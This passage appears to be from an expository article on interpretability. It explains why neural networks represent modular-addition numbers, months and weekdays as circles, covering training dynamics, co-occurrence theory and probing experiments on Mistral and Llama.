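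We still need to find the possible values of m. The shift by t changes no distances, so we can ignore it. Multiplying every number by m has the same effect on the distances as multiplying every frequency by m. Cosine waves with different frequencies from 1 to 56 are linearly independent, so the distances stay the same only if multiplying by m leaves the five frequencies unchanged or reorders them, counting k and 113 − k as one frequency.

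Multiplying by 3, for example, sends 14 to 42, which is on the list, but it sends 42 to 126, which is 13 modulo 113 and not on the list.

A counting argument can replace checking every multiplier this way. The multipliers m and −m have the same effect on the frequencies, so the 112 multipliers form 56 pairs, and these pairs form a group. Let h be the number of pairs that map the list of five frequencies to itself. These h pairs form a subgroup, so h divides 56.

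The number h must also divide 5. Because 113 is prime, mk = k or mk = −k only when m is 1 or −1, so every other pair moves every frequency. The h pairs therefore send any one frequency to h different frequencies, which splits the five frequencies into sets of h. Only 1 divides both 5 and 56, so m is 1 or −1, and exactly 226 relabellings preserve the distances.

The little-used sixth frequency doesn't change this. With six frequencies, h could be 2 only if multiplying by 15 preserved the list. Multiplying by 15 sends 14 to 16 and 35 to 40. Neither 16 nor 40 is among the original five frequencies, and the sixth can equal only one of them.

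The four additional circles help the network separate the right answer from its close competitors, but they don't help identify the numbers, since five circles leave the same 226 relabellings as one.

### What makes a vector stand for 14

The distances alone don't narrow down which number any particular vector stands for, because a rotation can carry 14 to any other number.

They do determine which pairs of vectors are the same number of steps apart. If the step from the vector for 12 to the vector for 13 equals the step from 13 to 14, the two steps stay equal under every rotation. A reflection reverses the direction of both steps but keeps them equal.

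If the inputs and answers share one set of labels, the sums the network computes determine which vector stands for 0. That leaves only two of the 226 distance-preserving relabellings, the identity and negation, so the vector stands for either 14 or 99.

However, the figure of 226 starts from one correct assignment and counts the assignments that preserve every distance between numbers. On the frequency-14 circle, for example, 14 must stay nearer to 22 than to 15. Modular addition gives no reason for numbers that differ by 8 to be especially close on any circle. Nanda and colleagues determined that the frequency was 14, not 1, by following the tokens around the circle in the order of their usual numbers.

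Someone who had only the unlabelled vectors wouldn't know the frequencies. They could look for a numbering in which the distance between two vectors depends only on the difference between their numbers. In any such numbering, "add one" preserves the distances and visits all 113 vectors before returning to the start. By the proof above, "add one" must then be a rotation by a non-zero number of steps. There are 112 choices for that rotation and 113 for the vector to call 0, so 12,656 numberings would fit. These numberings give 56 different lists of frequencies, including 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and 1, 3, 11, 36 and 54.

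The following table shows how many numberings remain in each case. It assumes that inputs and answers share one set of labels.

| What we know about the network | Numberings that fit | What the vector for 14 could stand for |
|---|---:|---|
| Distances, but not the frequencies | 12,656 | any number |
| Distances and the five frequencies | 226 | any number |
| Sums | 112 | any number except 0 |
| Sums and distances, but not the frequencies | 112 | any number except 0 |
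| Sums, distances and the five frequencies | 2 | 14 or 99 |
| The number each token stands for | 1 | 14 |

If we know the sums, the distances exclude no more numberings until we also know the frequencies. Knowing the frequencies excludes 110 of the 112 numberings, but this is because the frequencies depend on how the tokens' usual numbers lie on the circles. Most of the narrowing from 112 numberings to two therefore depends on the token assignment as well as the geometry.

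Whether this vector represents 14 or 99 depends on which token the embedding table assigns it to. Millière and Buckner describe the embedding as having essentially memorised a rotation for each number. The network looks up each token's position and computes only what follows from it.

The token stands for 14 by a convention of the researchers who wrote the training data. They could have swapped the names of every number and its negative without making any sum false, much as mathematicians could swap i and −i. The random 30% of sums used for training would almost certainly look different after the swap, but the network eventually answers the full table, which would look the same.

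## Why training runs settle on different circles

The frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 came from a single training run. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a different kind of network, which reads its input one token at a time, on 30% of the same table modulo 113. Its circles had the frequencies 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. Both networks add correctly, but they have no frequency in common. Neighbours on the second network's circles differ by 12, 15, 17, 19, 23 or 39, depending on the circle, and neighbours on the first network's circles don't differ by any of these amounts.

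### The table treats every frequency alike

Suppose each token x in a trained network takes the embedding and unembedding vectors that token mx had. Because the multiplier m preserves the addition table, the network's error over the whole table doesn't change, and neither does the total size of its weights. But each circle of frequency k becomes a circle of frequency mk. If the modulus is prime, then for any two non-zero frequencies some m turns one into the other, so neither can be better than the other for learning the full table.

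The starting weights don't favour a frequency on average either, because researchers normally draw them at random without regard to which token they belong to. Over many runs on the full table, each frequency should therefore turn up equally often. Within one run, the particular weights drawn must determine which frequencies the network learns.

The argument is weaker for a composite modulus, because a multiplier can't change which factors a frequency shares with the modulus. Modulo 66, for example, no multiplier turns frequency 5 into frequency 11. The table could therefore favour some frequencies, and apparently it does. McCracken and colleagues found that all the types of network they trained modulo 66 tended towards frequencies that share a factor with 66.

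### A race inside each neuron

He et al. worked out how one frequency comes to dominate a neuron. The network in their main experiments has 512 neurons, each with 23 input weights, one for each number modulo 23, and 23 output weights, one for each possible answer. Given a and b, a neuron adds the two matching input weights and applies a non-linear function to the sum. For each answer, it then multiplies the result by the matching output weight and adds the product to that answer's score.

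Any list of 23 weights is a constant plus 11 cosine waves, one per frequency, so a neuron with random weights contains every frequency at once. For frequency k, with w = 2πk/23, the two waves are

input: α cos(wx + φ)  output: β cos(wc + ψ)

where α and β are the waves' sizes, and the phases φ and ψ determine where they peak.

The theory takes squaring as the non-linear function. Squaring the sum of the input waves for a and b produces, among other terms, a wave in a + b with phase 2φ. The output wave supports the right answer best when its own phase ψ equals 2φ, so the misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ. While the weights are small, training on the full table changes these quantities at the following rates, where p is the modulus:

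dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

A well-aligned frequency grows, and it grows faster the larger it already is. A frequency more than a quarter-turn out of alignment shrinks at first. If α and β start out equal, the third equation always moves D towards zero, so such a frequency can recover, but its growth is delayed. At this stage, no frequency's equations contain the size of any other, so the process is more like a race than a competition, as He et al. call it.

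Small initial differences between frequencies can become large during training. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned and α = √2β for both, which reduces the equations to dβ/dt = 2pβ². If one starts 10% larger, then by the time the smaller has grown tenfold, the larger has grown a hundredfold and is 11 times the size of the smaller.

He et al. prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate, with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows. When they also varied the starting sizes, frequencies that started larger had the advantage. Squaring isn't essential to the outcome. With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, a neuron that starts with one frequency keeps it and gains only faint traces of its multiples.

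Frequencies compete separately within each neuron. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, every frequency dominates in at least one neuron, so this network as a whole has all 11. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a learned embedding or a second hidden layer to a network of this kind sharply reduces the number of frequencies, but they don't know why.

### Which circles survive

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked whole circles in a network with a learned embedding, trained on addition modulo 59. The random initial embedding contains all 29 frequencies at roughly similar strengths, but usually only three to five survive training.

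Ding and colleagues trained 50 times from the same initial embedding, redrawing the other weights and the training pairs each time, and repeated this for ten embeddings. The stronger a frequency was in the initial embedding, the more often it survived training, with a correlation of 0.85. When they made one frequency much stronger than the rest before training, its survival rate rose to nearly 100%, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely survived.

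They report that a simple classifier could tell surviving circles from dying ones with 83.8% accuracy, using each circle's initial strength and early growth. This is much weaker evidence than the intervention because the accuracy is hard to interpret. If four of 29 circles survive, guessing that every circle dies is right 86% of the time, so 83.8% is impressive only if the test contained similar numbers of surviving and dying circles.

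Weight decay limits how many circles remain. When Ding and colleagues trained without it, all 29 remained and the network failed to generalise. The number fell as they increased weight decay, but training didn't reduce the embedding to a single circle in any of their experiments. Even when they deleted every frequency but one before training, others reappeared and the network ended with four.

Training on only part of the table introduces another asymmetry. A multiplier turns a random sample of sums into a different sample. Doubling, for example, turns 3 + 5 into 6 + 10, and the training set may contain only the first. One frequency can therefore fit the training sums better than another, even though both fit the whole table equally well.

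He and colleagues saw the training sample's influence when they trained on 75% of the table. After about 1,000 steps, the network had learned the training pairs whose reverse was also in the training set, while its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero. By the time it had memorised them all, each neuron was developing a leading frequency, with a residue of other frequencies. Weight decay then removed the residue, and the error on unseen sums fell.

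In Ding and colleagues' experiment, different circles could survive training from the same initial embedding, so the embedding alone doesn't determine which circles survive. The experiment can't separate the effects of the training pairs and the remaining weights, because both changed together.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks may also differ in how they use a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a "clock" method, which adds angles, and a "pizza" method, which starts by averaging the two numbers' vectors.

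A clock face shows why averaging works. The pairs 1 and 5 and 2 and 4 both add up to 6, and their midpoints lie on the line through the centre and 3. The midpoint between 8 and 10 lies on the same line, on the far side of the centre, and 8 + 10 is also 6 modulo 12. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so finding the line gives the answer. The regions closest to each line look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

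In general, on a circle where w is the angle from one number to the next, the midpoint for a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This has half the angle of a + b, and the first factor can flip it to the opposite side. Doubling the angle removes both problems. A network can do this approximately by taking absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score for an answer c is

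|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The clock's score is just the second cosine. The pizza's extra factor makes it unreliable when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but the midpoint of each pair is the centre. Using several circles can compensate for this, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency needn't be opposite at another.

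Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had uniform attention, which gives both inputs the same fixed weight and so can't multiply them together as the clock requires. They used three tests:

- They measured whether a small change to a's vector affects an answer's score in the same way as the same change to b's vector. It should in a pizza, which uses only the average. The similarity was 99.37% with uniform attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention.
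- They measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. A low value indicates a pizza, because there the difference largely determines the score. The values were 0.17 and 0.85.
- They removed all but one circle from the embedding. With uniform attention, accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. With ordinary attention, accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

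For each of the three main circles in the uniform-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. When Zhong and colleagues blended uniform and ordinary attention, the networks shifted from the pizza method to the clock method as ordinary attention was given more weight. But the type of attention doesn't strictly determine the method, since after several tries they also found the pizza method in a very wide transformer with ordinary attention.

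Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are two algorithms. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and re-examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer after attention, where a true clock would have produced a ring, the supposed clock formed the same filled disc of midpoints as the pizza. Almost all of its neurons responded to a and b with waves of nearly the same phase, which makes the response depend on the sum of the two vectors.

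The dispute is partly about degree. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that neither numerical test always separates networks with ordinary attention from those with uniform attention, but their statistics show a clear difference between the two groups. A few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also respond directly to a + b, as the clock method requires.

Their results do show a clearer contrast when a network receives the vectors for a and b side by side instead of adding them first. Its first layer then keeps the two positions separate, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. So networks can use the same circle of numbers in different computations, whether or not ordinary attention produces a true clock. The difference doesn't help identify the numbers, because replacing a, b and c with their negatives leaves both the clock's and the pizza's scores unchanged.

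### One algorithm behind the variants

McCracken and colleagues propose that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5.

A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, and each neuron instead responds to an arc of numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency. Modulo 113, an arc of the frequency-14 circle might contain 0, 8 and 16, and an arc of the frequency-35 circle might contain 79, 8 and 50. Each arc gives a rough list of candidates, and 8 is the only number on both lists.

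The theory also explains why the particular frequencies matter so little. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound for frequencies drawn at random, assuming that each contributes a cosine of equal weight to the scores. Modulo 113, the bound implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer 0.4 above every other answer, out of a maximum of 4. Even after training, a network can do without individual circles. Removing any one of the six frequencies from Rangamani's network left its accuracy at 99.4% or higher, although removing four cut it to 28.3%.

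To test whether real networks fit this description, McCracken and colleagues replaced first-layer neurons with the sum of a fitted wave in a and a fitted wave in b. Accuracy held up across every kind of network they studied and many training settings. In the deeper layers of transformers, they also had to add waves in a + b.

The proposal unifies the networks by leaving out how they compute the arcs, so it doesn't settle whether clock and pizza are different methods at a finer level. It also doesn't predict which frequencies a training run will keep, or how many neurons each frequency needs. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use similar structures for other groups, such as rearrangements of a list, but they rely on another team's results for everything except modular addition.

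### Is only the shared part content?

In one network trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the number 14 sits between 6 and 22 on a circle, while in another it sits between 33 and 108. One could argue that such differences are accidents of training, and that only what all runs have in common represents anything.

This is plausible for the order of the points, since nothing about addition favours representing 14 as especially close to its neighbours in either network. But the shared part isn't enough to identify 14. In runs on the full table, any list of frequencies is as likely as the list obtained by multiplying each frequency by m. Any geometry that all the runs share must therefore be unchanged by every multiplier, so it can't distinguish 14 from any other non-zero number. All successful runs do answer 17 when given the tokens for 14 and 3, but this is a fact about which tokens go with which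 answers, and it comes from the training data.

The differences between runs also help explain what a particular network does. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their pizza network to one circle, it failed on pairs that were nearly opposite on that circle, and the circle's frequency determines which pairs those are. A defender of the reply could fairly say that these errors reflect how the network computes rather than what it represents, but that would still not account for the identity of 14.

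It is also unclear which runs to compare. Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings, by their strict standard, in only 34% of their one-layer transformers. Others had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves. If content had to be common to all of these embeddings, the circles wouldn't count as content, even in the networks that add with them. McCracken and colleagues find more in common because they look at neurons and describe them more abstractly. So whether a circle counts as shared content would depend on which networks a researcher compared and how abstractly the researcher described them.

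## Months arranged in a circle by word co-occurrence

Small networks trained on modular arithmetic arrange numbers in a circle because adding angles solves the task. Models trained on ordinary text also place the months in a circle, although hardly any of that text consists of calendar sums. Karkada and colleagues trace this circle to how often the months appear near each other in text. January appears near February more often than near July, and in general the frequency depends on how far apart two months are in the year.

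The proofs concern word embedding models such as word2vec, which are older and much simpler than language models. A word embedding model gives each word a single vector and learns it only from which words appear near each other.

### A table of word pairs

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia, which came to about 2.7 billion words after cleaning. They kept the 25,000 most frequent words. They counted two words as appearing together if they were at most 16 words apart, and gave closer pairs more weight, with adjacent words counting 16 times as much as words 16 apart.

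Write P_ij for the probability that a pair drawn from these weighted counts consists of words i and j, and P_i for the overall probability of word i. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix records the departure from that:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

The entry is 0 if two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. It can't exceed 2. A more common measure, the logarithm of P_ij/(P_i P_j), gives similar values near 0 but is minus infinity for words that never appear together.

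Karkada and others showed earlier that training a model like word2vec comes close to finding the vectors whose dot products match this table as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The dot product of two vectors is positive when they point in similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. Words that often appear together therefore get vectors that point in similar directions.

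### Four seasons on a square

A made-up example with four words shows how a table can produce a circle. Suppose the entry is 2 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −2 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Winter | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Summer | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length, so every season has a vector of length √2. Neighbouring seasons have to be perpendicular, and opposite seasons have to point in opposite directions. The four seasons therefore lie on the corners of a square whose corners are √2 from the centre, for example

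winter (√2, 0), spring (0, √2), summer (−√2, 0), autumn (0, −√2).

We can also find this square from the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that the table only multiplies by a constant. The list (1, 0, −1, 0) is one, because multiplying the table by it gives (4, 0, −4, 0), four times the original. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) is another, also with the constant 4. The first list is a cosine wave sampled at four points, and the second is a sine wave sampled at the same points. The table turns the two remaining independent lists, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), into zeros, so two dimensions are enough.

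Because the cosine and the sine have the same constant, any mixture of them has it too. Adding them gives (1, 1, −1, −1), and subtracting the sine from the cosine gives (1, −1, −1, 1). With these as the axes, the seasons have the coordinates

winter (1, 1), spring (1, −1), summer (−1, −1), autumn (−1, 1).

All the dot products are unchanged, but winter has moved by 45 degrees and the seasons now run clockwise instead of anticlockwise. The table fits both versions equally well. If someone erased the row and column names, 8 of the 24 ways of restoring them would fit the numbers.

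### From seasons to months

Karkada and colleagues' key assumption about the months is that M_ij depends only on the distance between months i and j around the year, so the entry for January and February is the same as the entry for November and December. This makes the table circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

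Moving every month one place along leaves a circulant table unchanged, and it turns a wave into a mixture of the cosine and sine waves of the same frequency. This is why waves are the eigenvectors. If C(d) is the entry for two months d steps apart, the constant for frequency k is

λ_k = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12), summed over d = 0, 1, …, 11.

The cosine and sine waves of a given frequency share this constant, because the entry for d steps forwards equals the entry for d steps back. Together they put month m at the point

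√(λ_k/6) × (cos(2πkm/12), sin(2πkm/12)).

The pair of waves at frequency 1 forms a circle with the months in calendar order. Frequencies 2 to 5 each have a similar pair, and frequency 6 has a single wave that alternates between two values.

The circle at frequency 1 dominates because the co-occurrence entries fall off smoothly as months get farther apart. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential curve fits the month entries from Wikipedia very well, except those that pair a month with itself. Such a curve gives lower-frequency waves larger constants, so the first two principal components show the yearly circle. The third adds a wave of frequency 2, which bends the circle into the Pringle shape.

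The simplest form of the theory also assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for real text. A weaker assumption about the table gives the same waves. Using the simplest form, the researchers correctly predicted the relative sizes of the waves but usually got their overall scale wrong.

Since neighbouring months have the highest entries in the co-occurrence table, any relabelling that preserves the table must keep them adjacent. Only the 24 rotations and reflections of the year do this, and all 24 preserve the table. As in modular addition, the circles at other frequencies don't reduce this number.

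### How well real months fit

Storan and colleagues tested the prediction on a smaller, 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. They replaced each entry for a pair of months with the average for all pairs the same distance apart. The averages accounted for 87% of the variation among the entries, so how often two months appear together depends mostly on their distance around the year.

If the symmetry were exact, the constants would come in equal pairs, but the first two were 2.17 and 1.59, and the next two were 0.88 and 0.76. The typical angle between consecutive months was 31 degrees on the first circle and 66 degrees on the second, compared with predictions of 30 and 60.

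The researchers then compared the predicted and actual vectors for each month by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The cosine averaged 0.96 over the first four dimensions, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels at random.

Before scoring each circle, however, they rotated or reflected the prediction to best fit the data. This is the right way to test the shape, since the theory doesn't specify where on the circle January lies. But it also means moving every label one month along, or reversing their order, would have left the score at exactly 0.96. The comparison with shuffled labels is good evidence that the months lie in calendar order around a circle, but it can't identify which point is January.

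### The same circle from text written backwards

Karkada and colleagues count co-occurrence symmetrically, treating the words before and after each word the same way. "January" followed by "February" therefore adds the same amount to the table as "February" followed by "January".

The word counts that produce the circle contain no information about the direction of time. If the order of the words in every Wikipedia article were reversed, "from March to June" would become "June to March from", but every pair of words would still be the same distance apart, so the entries in the table and the embeddings would stay the same.

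Knowing which row is January doesn't help, because the table still doesn't show whether December or February comes next.

Storan and colleagues prove this more generally. If a symmetric table stays the same under every rotation of a cycle, the entry for any step must equal the entry for the same step in the opposite direction. A symmetric table for the months that stays the same under all twelve rotations must therefore also stay the same under the reflections.

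### Other symmetries, including Bach's chords

Storan and colleagues prove a theorem about symmetric word statistics that covers the months and any other set of words that is a torsor for some group of relabellings. If all of these relabellings leave the co-occurrence table unchanged, the possible coordinates of the embeddings come from the group's irreducible representations, the smallest building blocks for writing the group's operations as matrices. For the twelve rotations of the year, these are cosine and sine waves, and the text determines only how large each wave is.

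The base word is again arbitrary. Choosing June instead of January changes the table's row labels but not its numbers, so the embeddings stay the same.

Storan and colleagues' musical example has a different dihedral symmetry. They treated the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales as words and counted which chords appeared close together. Transposing moves every chord up or down by the same amount, and inverting turns the chords upside down, which swaps major and minor. A table whose entries stay the same under both operations accounted for 82.2% of the variation in the counts, compared with 83.0% for a table whose entries need only stay the same under transposition. The major and minor chords formed interleaved circles, in the order of the circle of fifths.

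A reflection of the year can leave some months in place, but every inversion moves every chord. If the musical symmetry were exact, someone with only the unlabelled table couldn't tell the major chords from the minor ones.

### Deleting every count between two months

So far the circle seems to depend on how often the months appear near one another. To test this, Karkada and colleagues set every entry for a pair of months to 0, the value for words that appear together exactly as often as chance predicts. They then computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions from the rest of the table.

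The months still formed a circle in the right order. The researchers left out "May" when choosing the plane, because the verb "may" distorts its counts. The dot products between the months were also very close to the entries the researchers had deleted.

The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often near "August". Months that are close together in the year appear near such words at similar rates.

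The four seasons show how this works. Suppose we set all the entries between seasons to 0 and add four words, each with its own season:

| | ski | blossom | beach | harvest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Winter | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Summer | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Winter's vector now has to point towards "ski" and away from "beach", and summer's has to do the opposite. Likewise, spring's has to point towards "blossom" and away from "harvest", and autumn's has to do the opposite. When a model compresses this table into its strongest patterns, the seasons again form the corners of a square, although no season is directly connected to another.

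A model with 25,000 dimensions could reproduce every entry in the table, including the zeros, but one with 1,000 must compress the table and keeps only the strongest patterns. Karkada and colleagues show that the seasonal pattern strengthens in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the month entries changes only 144 numbers, however large the vocabulary, so it hardly disturbs the seasonal pattern when the vocabulary is large.

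They also tried much smaller tables, again without co-occurrences between months. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not, because they have no season and so contain no information about which months are close together. In further tests, the reconstruction improved as they added words, and faster with seasonal words than with words chosen at random.

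The researchers chose the most seasonal words by scoring each word's relation to the months, using the months' known order. The small tests therefore show that seasonal words contain the order of the year, but not that someone could have picked out those words without already knowing that order. The full-vocabulary test doesn't have this limitation because it didn't select words this way.

### How "ski" can identify January

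Seasonal words restore the circle. They also connect particular months with particular times of year, which the counts among the months alone can't do.

In the table of seasons and words, rotating the seasons while leaving the four words in place would pair winter with "blossom", which contradicts the entries. The "ski" entries alone rule out every rotation, but they are the same for spring and autumn, so those two could still be swapped. The "beach" entries are also the same for spring and autumn, but the "blossom" entries differ, so "ski" and "blossom" together leave only one possible assignment of the seasons.

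In text written mainly by Australians, "ski" would presumably appear more often near "July" than near "January". The co-occurrence entries for pairs of months could be identical to those from English Wikipedia, but the seasonal words would sit on the opposite side of the circle. The seasonal words therefore add information that the co-occurrences among the twelve months don't contain.

This argument assumes that we know which row is "ski". If we erased the names of both the four words and the seasons, we could rotate the two sets together, and eight relabellings would again fit. Karkada and colleagues describe an idealised vocabulary with the same property. Its seasonal words peak at evenly spaced times of the year, and each rises and falls around its peak in the same way. This vocabulary produces a circle of months but, like the months, has no starting point.

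Real vocabularies are much less regular. "Ski" also appears near words for mountains, "beach" near words for coasts and "Christmas" near words for churches, and some parts of the year have more seasonal words than others. Someone with enough patience could probably use these irregularities to restore the names to an unlabelled copy of the full table from the pattern of entries alone.

Karkada and colleagues don't test this, and exact symmetry would be the wrong standard for it, because even the real table of month pairs has small irregularities that might help to identify a month. Moving every month six places along changes the entries between months only slightly, but it changes the entries between months and other words much more, connecting "ski" with summer and "beach" with winter.

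Even with the whole vocabulary, the table doesn't show the direction of time, because reversing the text leaves all 25,000 rows unchanged. The table could identify the rows for October and December without showing which month comes first. Readers can add the direction only from their knowledge of the calendar.

### When a model has room to spare

The circle also depends on how much a model has to compress. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an influential earlier paper, examined how networks represent more features than they have dimensions, focusing mostly on features that occur independently. Overlap between such features is undesirable, so the best arrangements keep them well apart, often at the corners of regular solids.

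Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that overlap can help when features tend to occur together. They listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of many Wikipedia passages, ignoring word order. They then trained a small network to compress each list into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct it.

The months formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they tend to appear with. The network used this overlap between the words. The presence of "December" in a passage raised the network's estimate that the passage also contained "Christmas". If the passage contained all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

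When Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the circle disappeared. The months' vectors became nearly perpendicular, while Roman numerals, which are rarer, still showed an ordered structure. In a simpler experiment with twelve artificial "months", the network formed a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own direction.

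Twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length are all equally far apart, so all 479,001,600 relabellings of the months preserve their distances, compared with 24 for evenly spaced points on a circle. A network with this arrangement can still record without error which months a passage contains, even though the geometry doesn't encode the order of the months.

Circles can also form without correlations in the data. Networks trained on modular addition form them even when every pair of numbers appears together equally often. Prieto and colleagues attribute those circles to the calculation, which requires the sine and cosine values. A circle of months in a language model could come from correlations, calculation, or both, and we can't tell which from its shape alone.

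### From word embeddings to language models

Several findings suggest the theory extends beyond word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shape for the months in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Storan and colleagues re-examined the internal vectors that seven language models assign to 188 stars and constellations. If co-occurrence depends only on how far apart two objects are in the sky, the theory predicts the waves that fit on a sphere, ordered from slowest to fastest. Five of the seven models showed this order.

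These matches between a prediction and a finished model don't establish that co-occurrence caused the geometry. The deletion experiment changed the table for a word embedding model, and nobody in either study retrained a language model on text without months near one another. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only trained word embeddings and that applying them to a language model's internal vectors is an empirical assumption.

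The theory also doesn't cover how a model's internal vectors for a word vary from sentence to sentence. Gupta and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, changing the surrounding text shifts the vectors for all seven weekdays together without rotating them around the circle.

The largest difference is that a language model's training depends on word order. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so "January" followed by "February" is different evidence from "February" followed by "January", and text written backwards would train a different model. The proof that co-occurrence leaves out the direction of time therefore doesn't apply to language models, which could learn which month comes next from the same Wikipedia articles.

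## The weekday circle in Mistral and Llama

Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to count days, a simple test of whether a language model has learned which day follows which. They then moved the models' internal vectors around the weekday circle to see how the answers changed. Their study, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, was to their knowledge the first to show that a language model uses a circular representation of a concept.

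### How the circles came to light

The method that found the circles doesn't need the names of the days or their order. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds another network's internal vectors by adding together a few entries from a long list of vectors, called its dictionary. The dictionaries for Mistral had 65,536 entries each, sixteen times the number of dimensions in the vectors. Training penalizes the number of entries used at once, which pushes the autoencoder to use as few as possible for each vector.

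Two dictionary entries could span the plane of a circle, but most points on the circle would then need both. This penalty is lower when many entries point in different directions around the plane, because each point then needs only the closest ones. Entries that point in similar directions are therefore likely to belong to the same feature. Engels and colleagues grouped the entries by the angles between them, rebuilt the model's vectors from one group at a time and plotted the results.

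The researchers sorted about 25,000 GPT-2 entries into 1,000 groups and looked through roughly half of the groups. One had the weekdays in order around a circle, another had the months, and a third had the years of the twentieth century. To check that these features were two-dimensional, the researchers measured whether the two coordinates could be split into independent quantities and whether the points piled up along a line. The weekday group ranked 9th of the 1,000 on a combined score. In Mistral, they looked through about 2,000 groups and found the weekdays and months again, but nothing else as clear. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

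### Forty-nine sums about the week

The test prompts ended in phrases such as "Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and durations of one to seven days gave 49 prompts, and twelve starting months and durations of one to twelve months gave 144. An answer counted as correct if the right day or month scored higher than all the others.

| | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---:|---:|
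| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear circles for both weekdays and months, yet it does no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic. A circle in calendar order is therefore not enough for a model to do the arithmetic. Mistral and Llama could solve the problems when they were phrased with weekdays or months, but both models failed when the same problems were written as plain modular addition, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

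The models' mistakes are far from symmetrical. In the published list of errors, 13 of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays are one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong months are one month too early. For example, it answered "Thursday" for four days from Monday, which is the result of counting Monday as the first day. Reversing the direction of the week would make these weekday answers one day too late. Llama 3 8B's errors are instead concentrated on particular days, and 18 of its 20 wrong answers are Tuesday or Thursday. So even if the circle itself were perfectly regular, the behaviour of the whole model would not look the same after a rotation or a reflection.

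### Moving a day around the circle

To find out whether the models use their circles, Engels and colleagues needed a way to change the day on the circle and nothing else. They used a probe, a simple map that a researcher fits to read a quantity off a network's internal vectors. They took the vectors at the weekday token and reduced each to its five main directions of spread. Call the resulting list of five numbers **z**, and number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6. The probe should send the vector for day a to the point

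c(a) = (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)),

which is one corner of a regular heptagon. It is the matrix P, with two rows and five columns, that makes the total error

Σ |P**z** − c(a)|²

over all the prompts as small as possible. This total is the probe's loss.

The probe can also run in reverse, to write a day into the network. Let **m** be the average of **z** over all the prompts. To make the circle show day b, the researchers replaced **z** with

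**m** + P⁺(c(b) − P**m**).

Here P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which converts a desired change in the probe's reading into the smallest change of vector that produces it. The researchers set everything outside the probe's plane to its average value, including the directions that the five numbers leave out. Replacing part of an internal vector during a run is called patching. The researchers computed the new point from the day's number alone, without running the model on a prompt that contained the new day.

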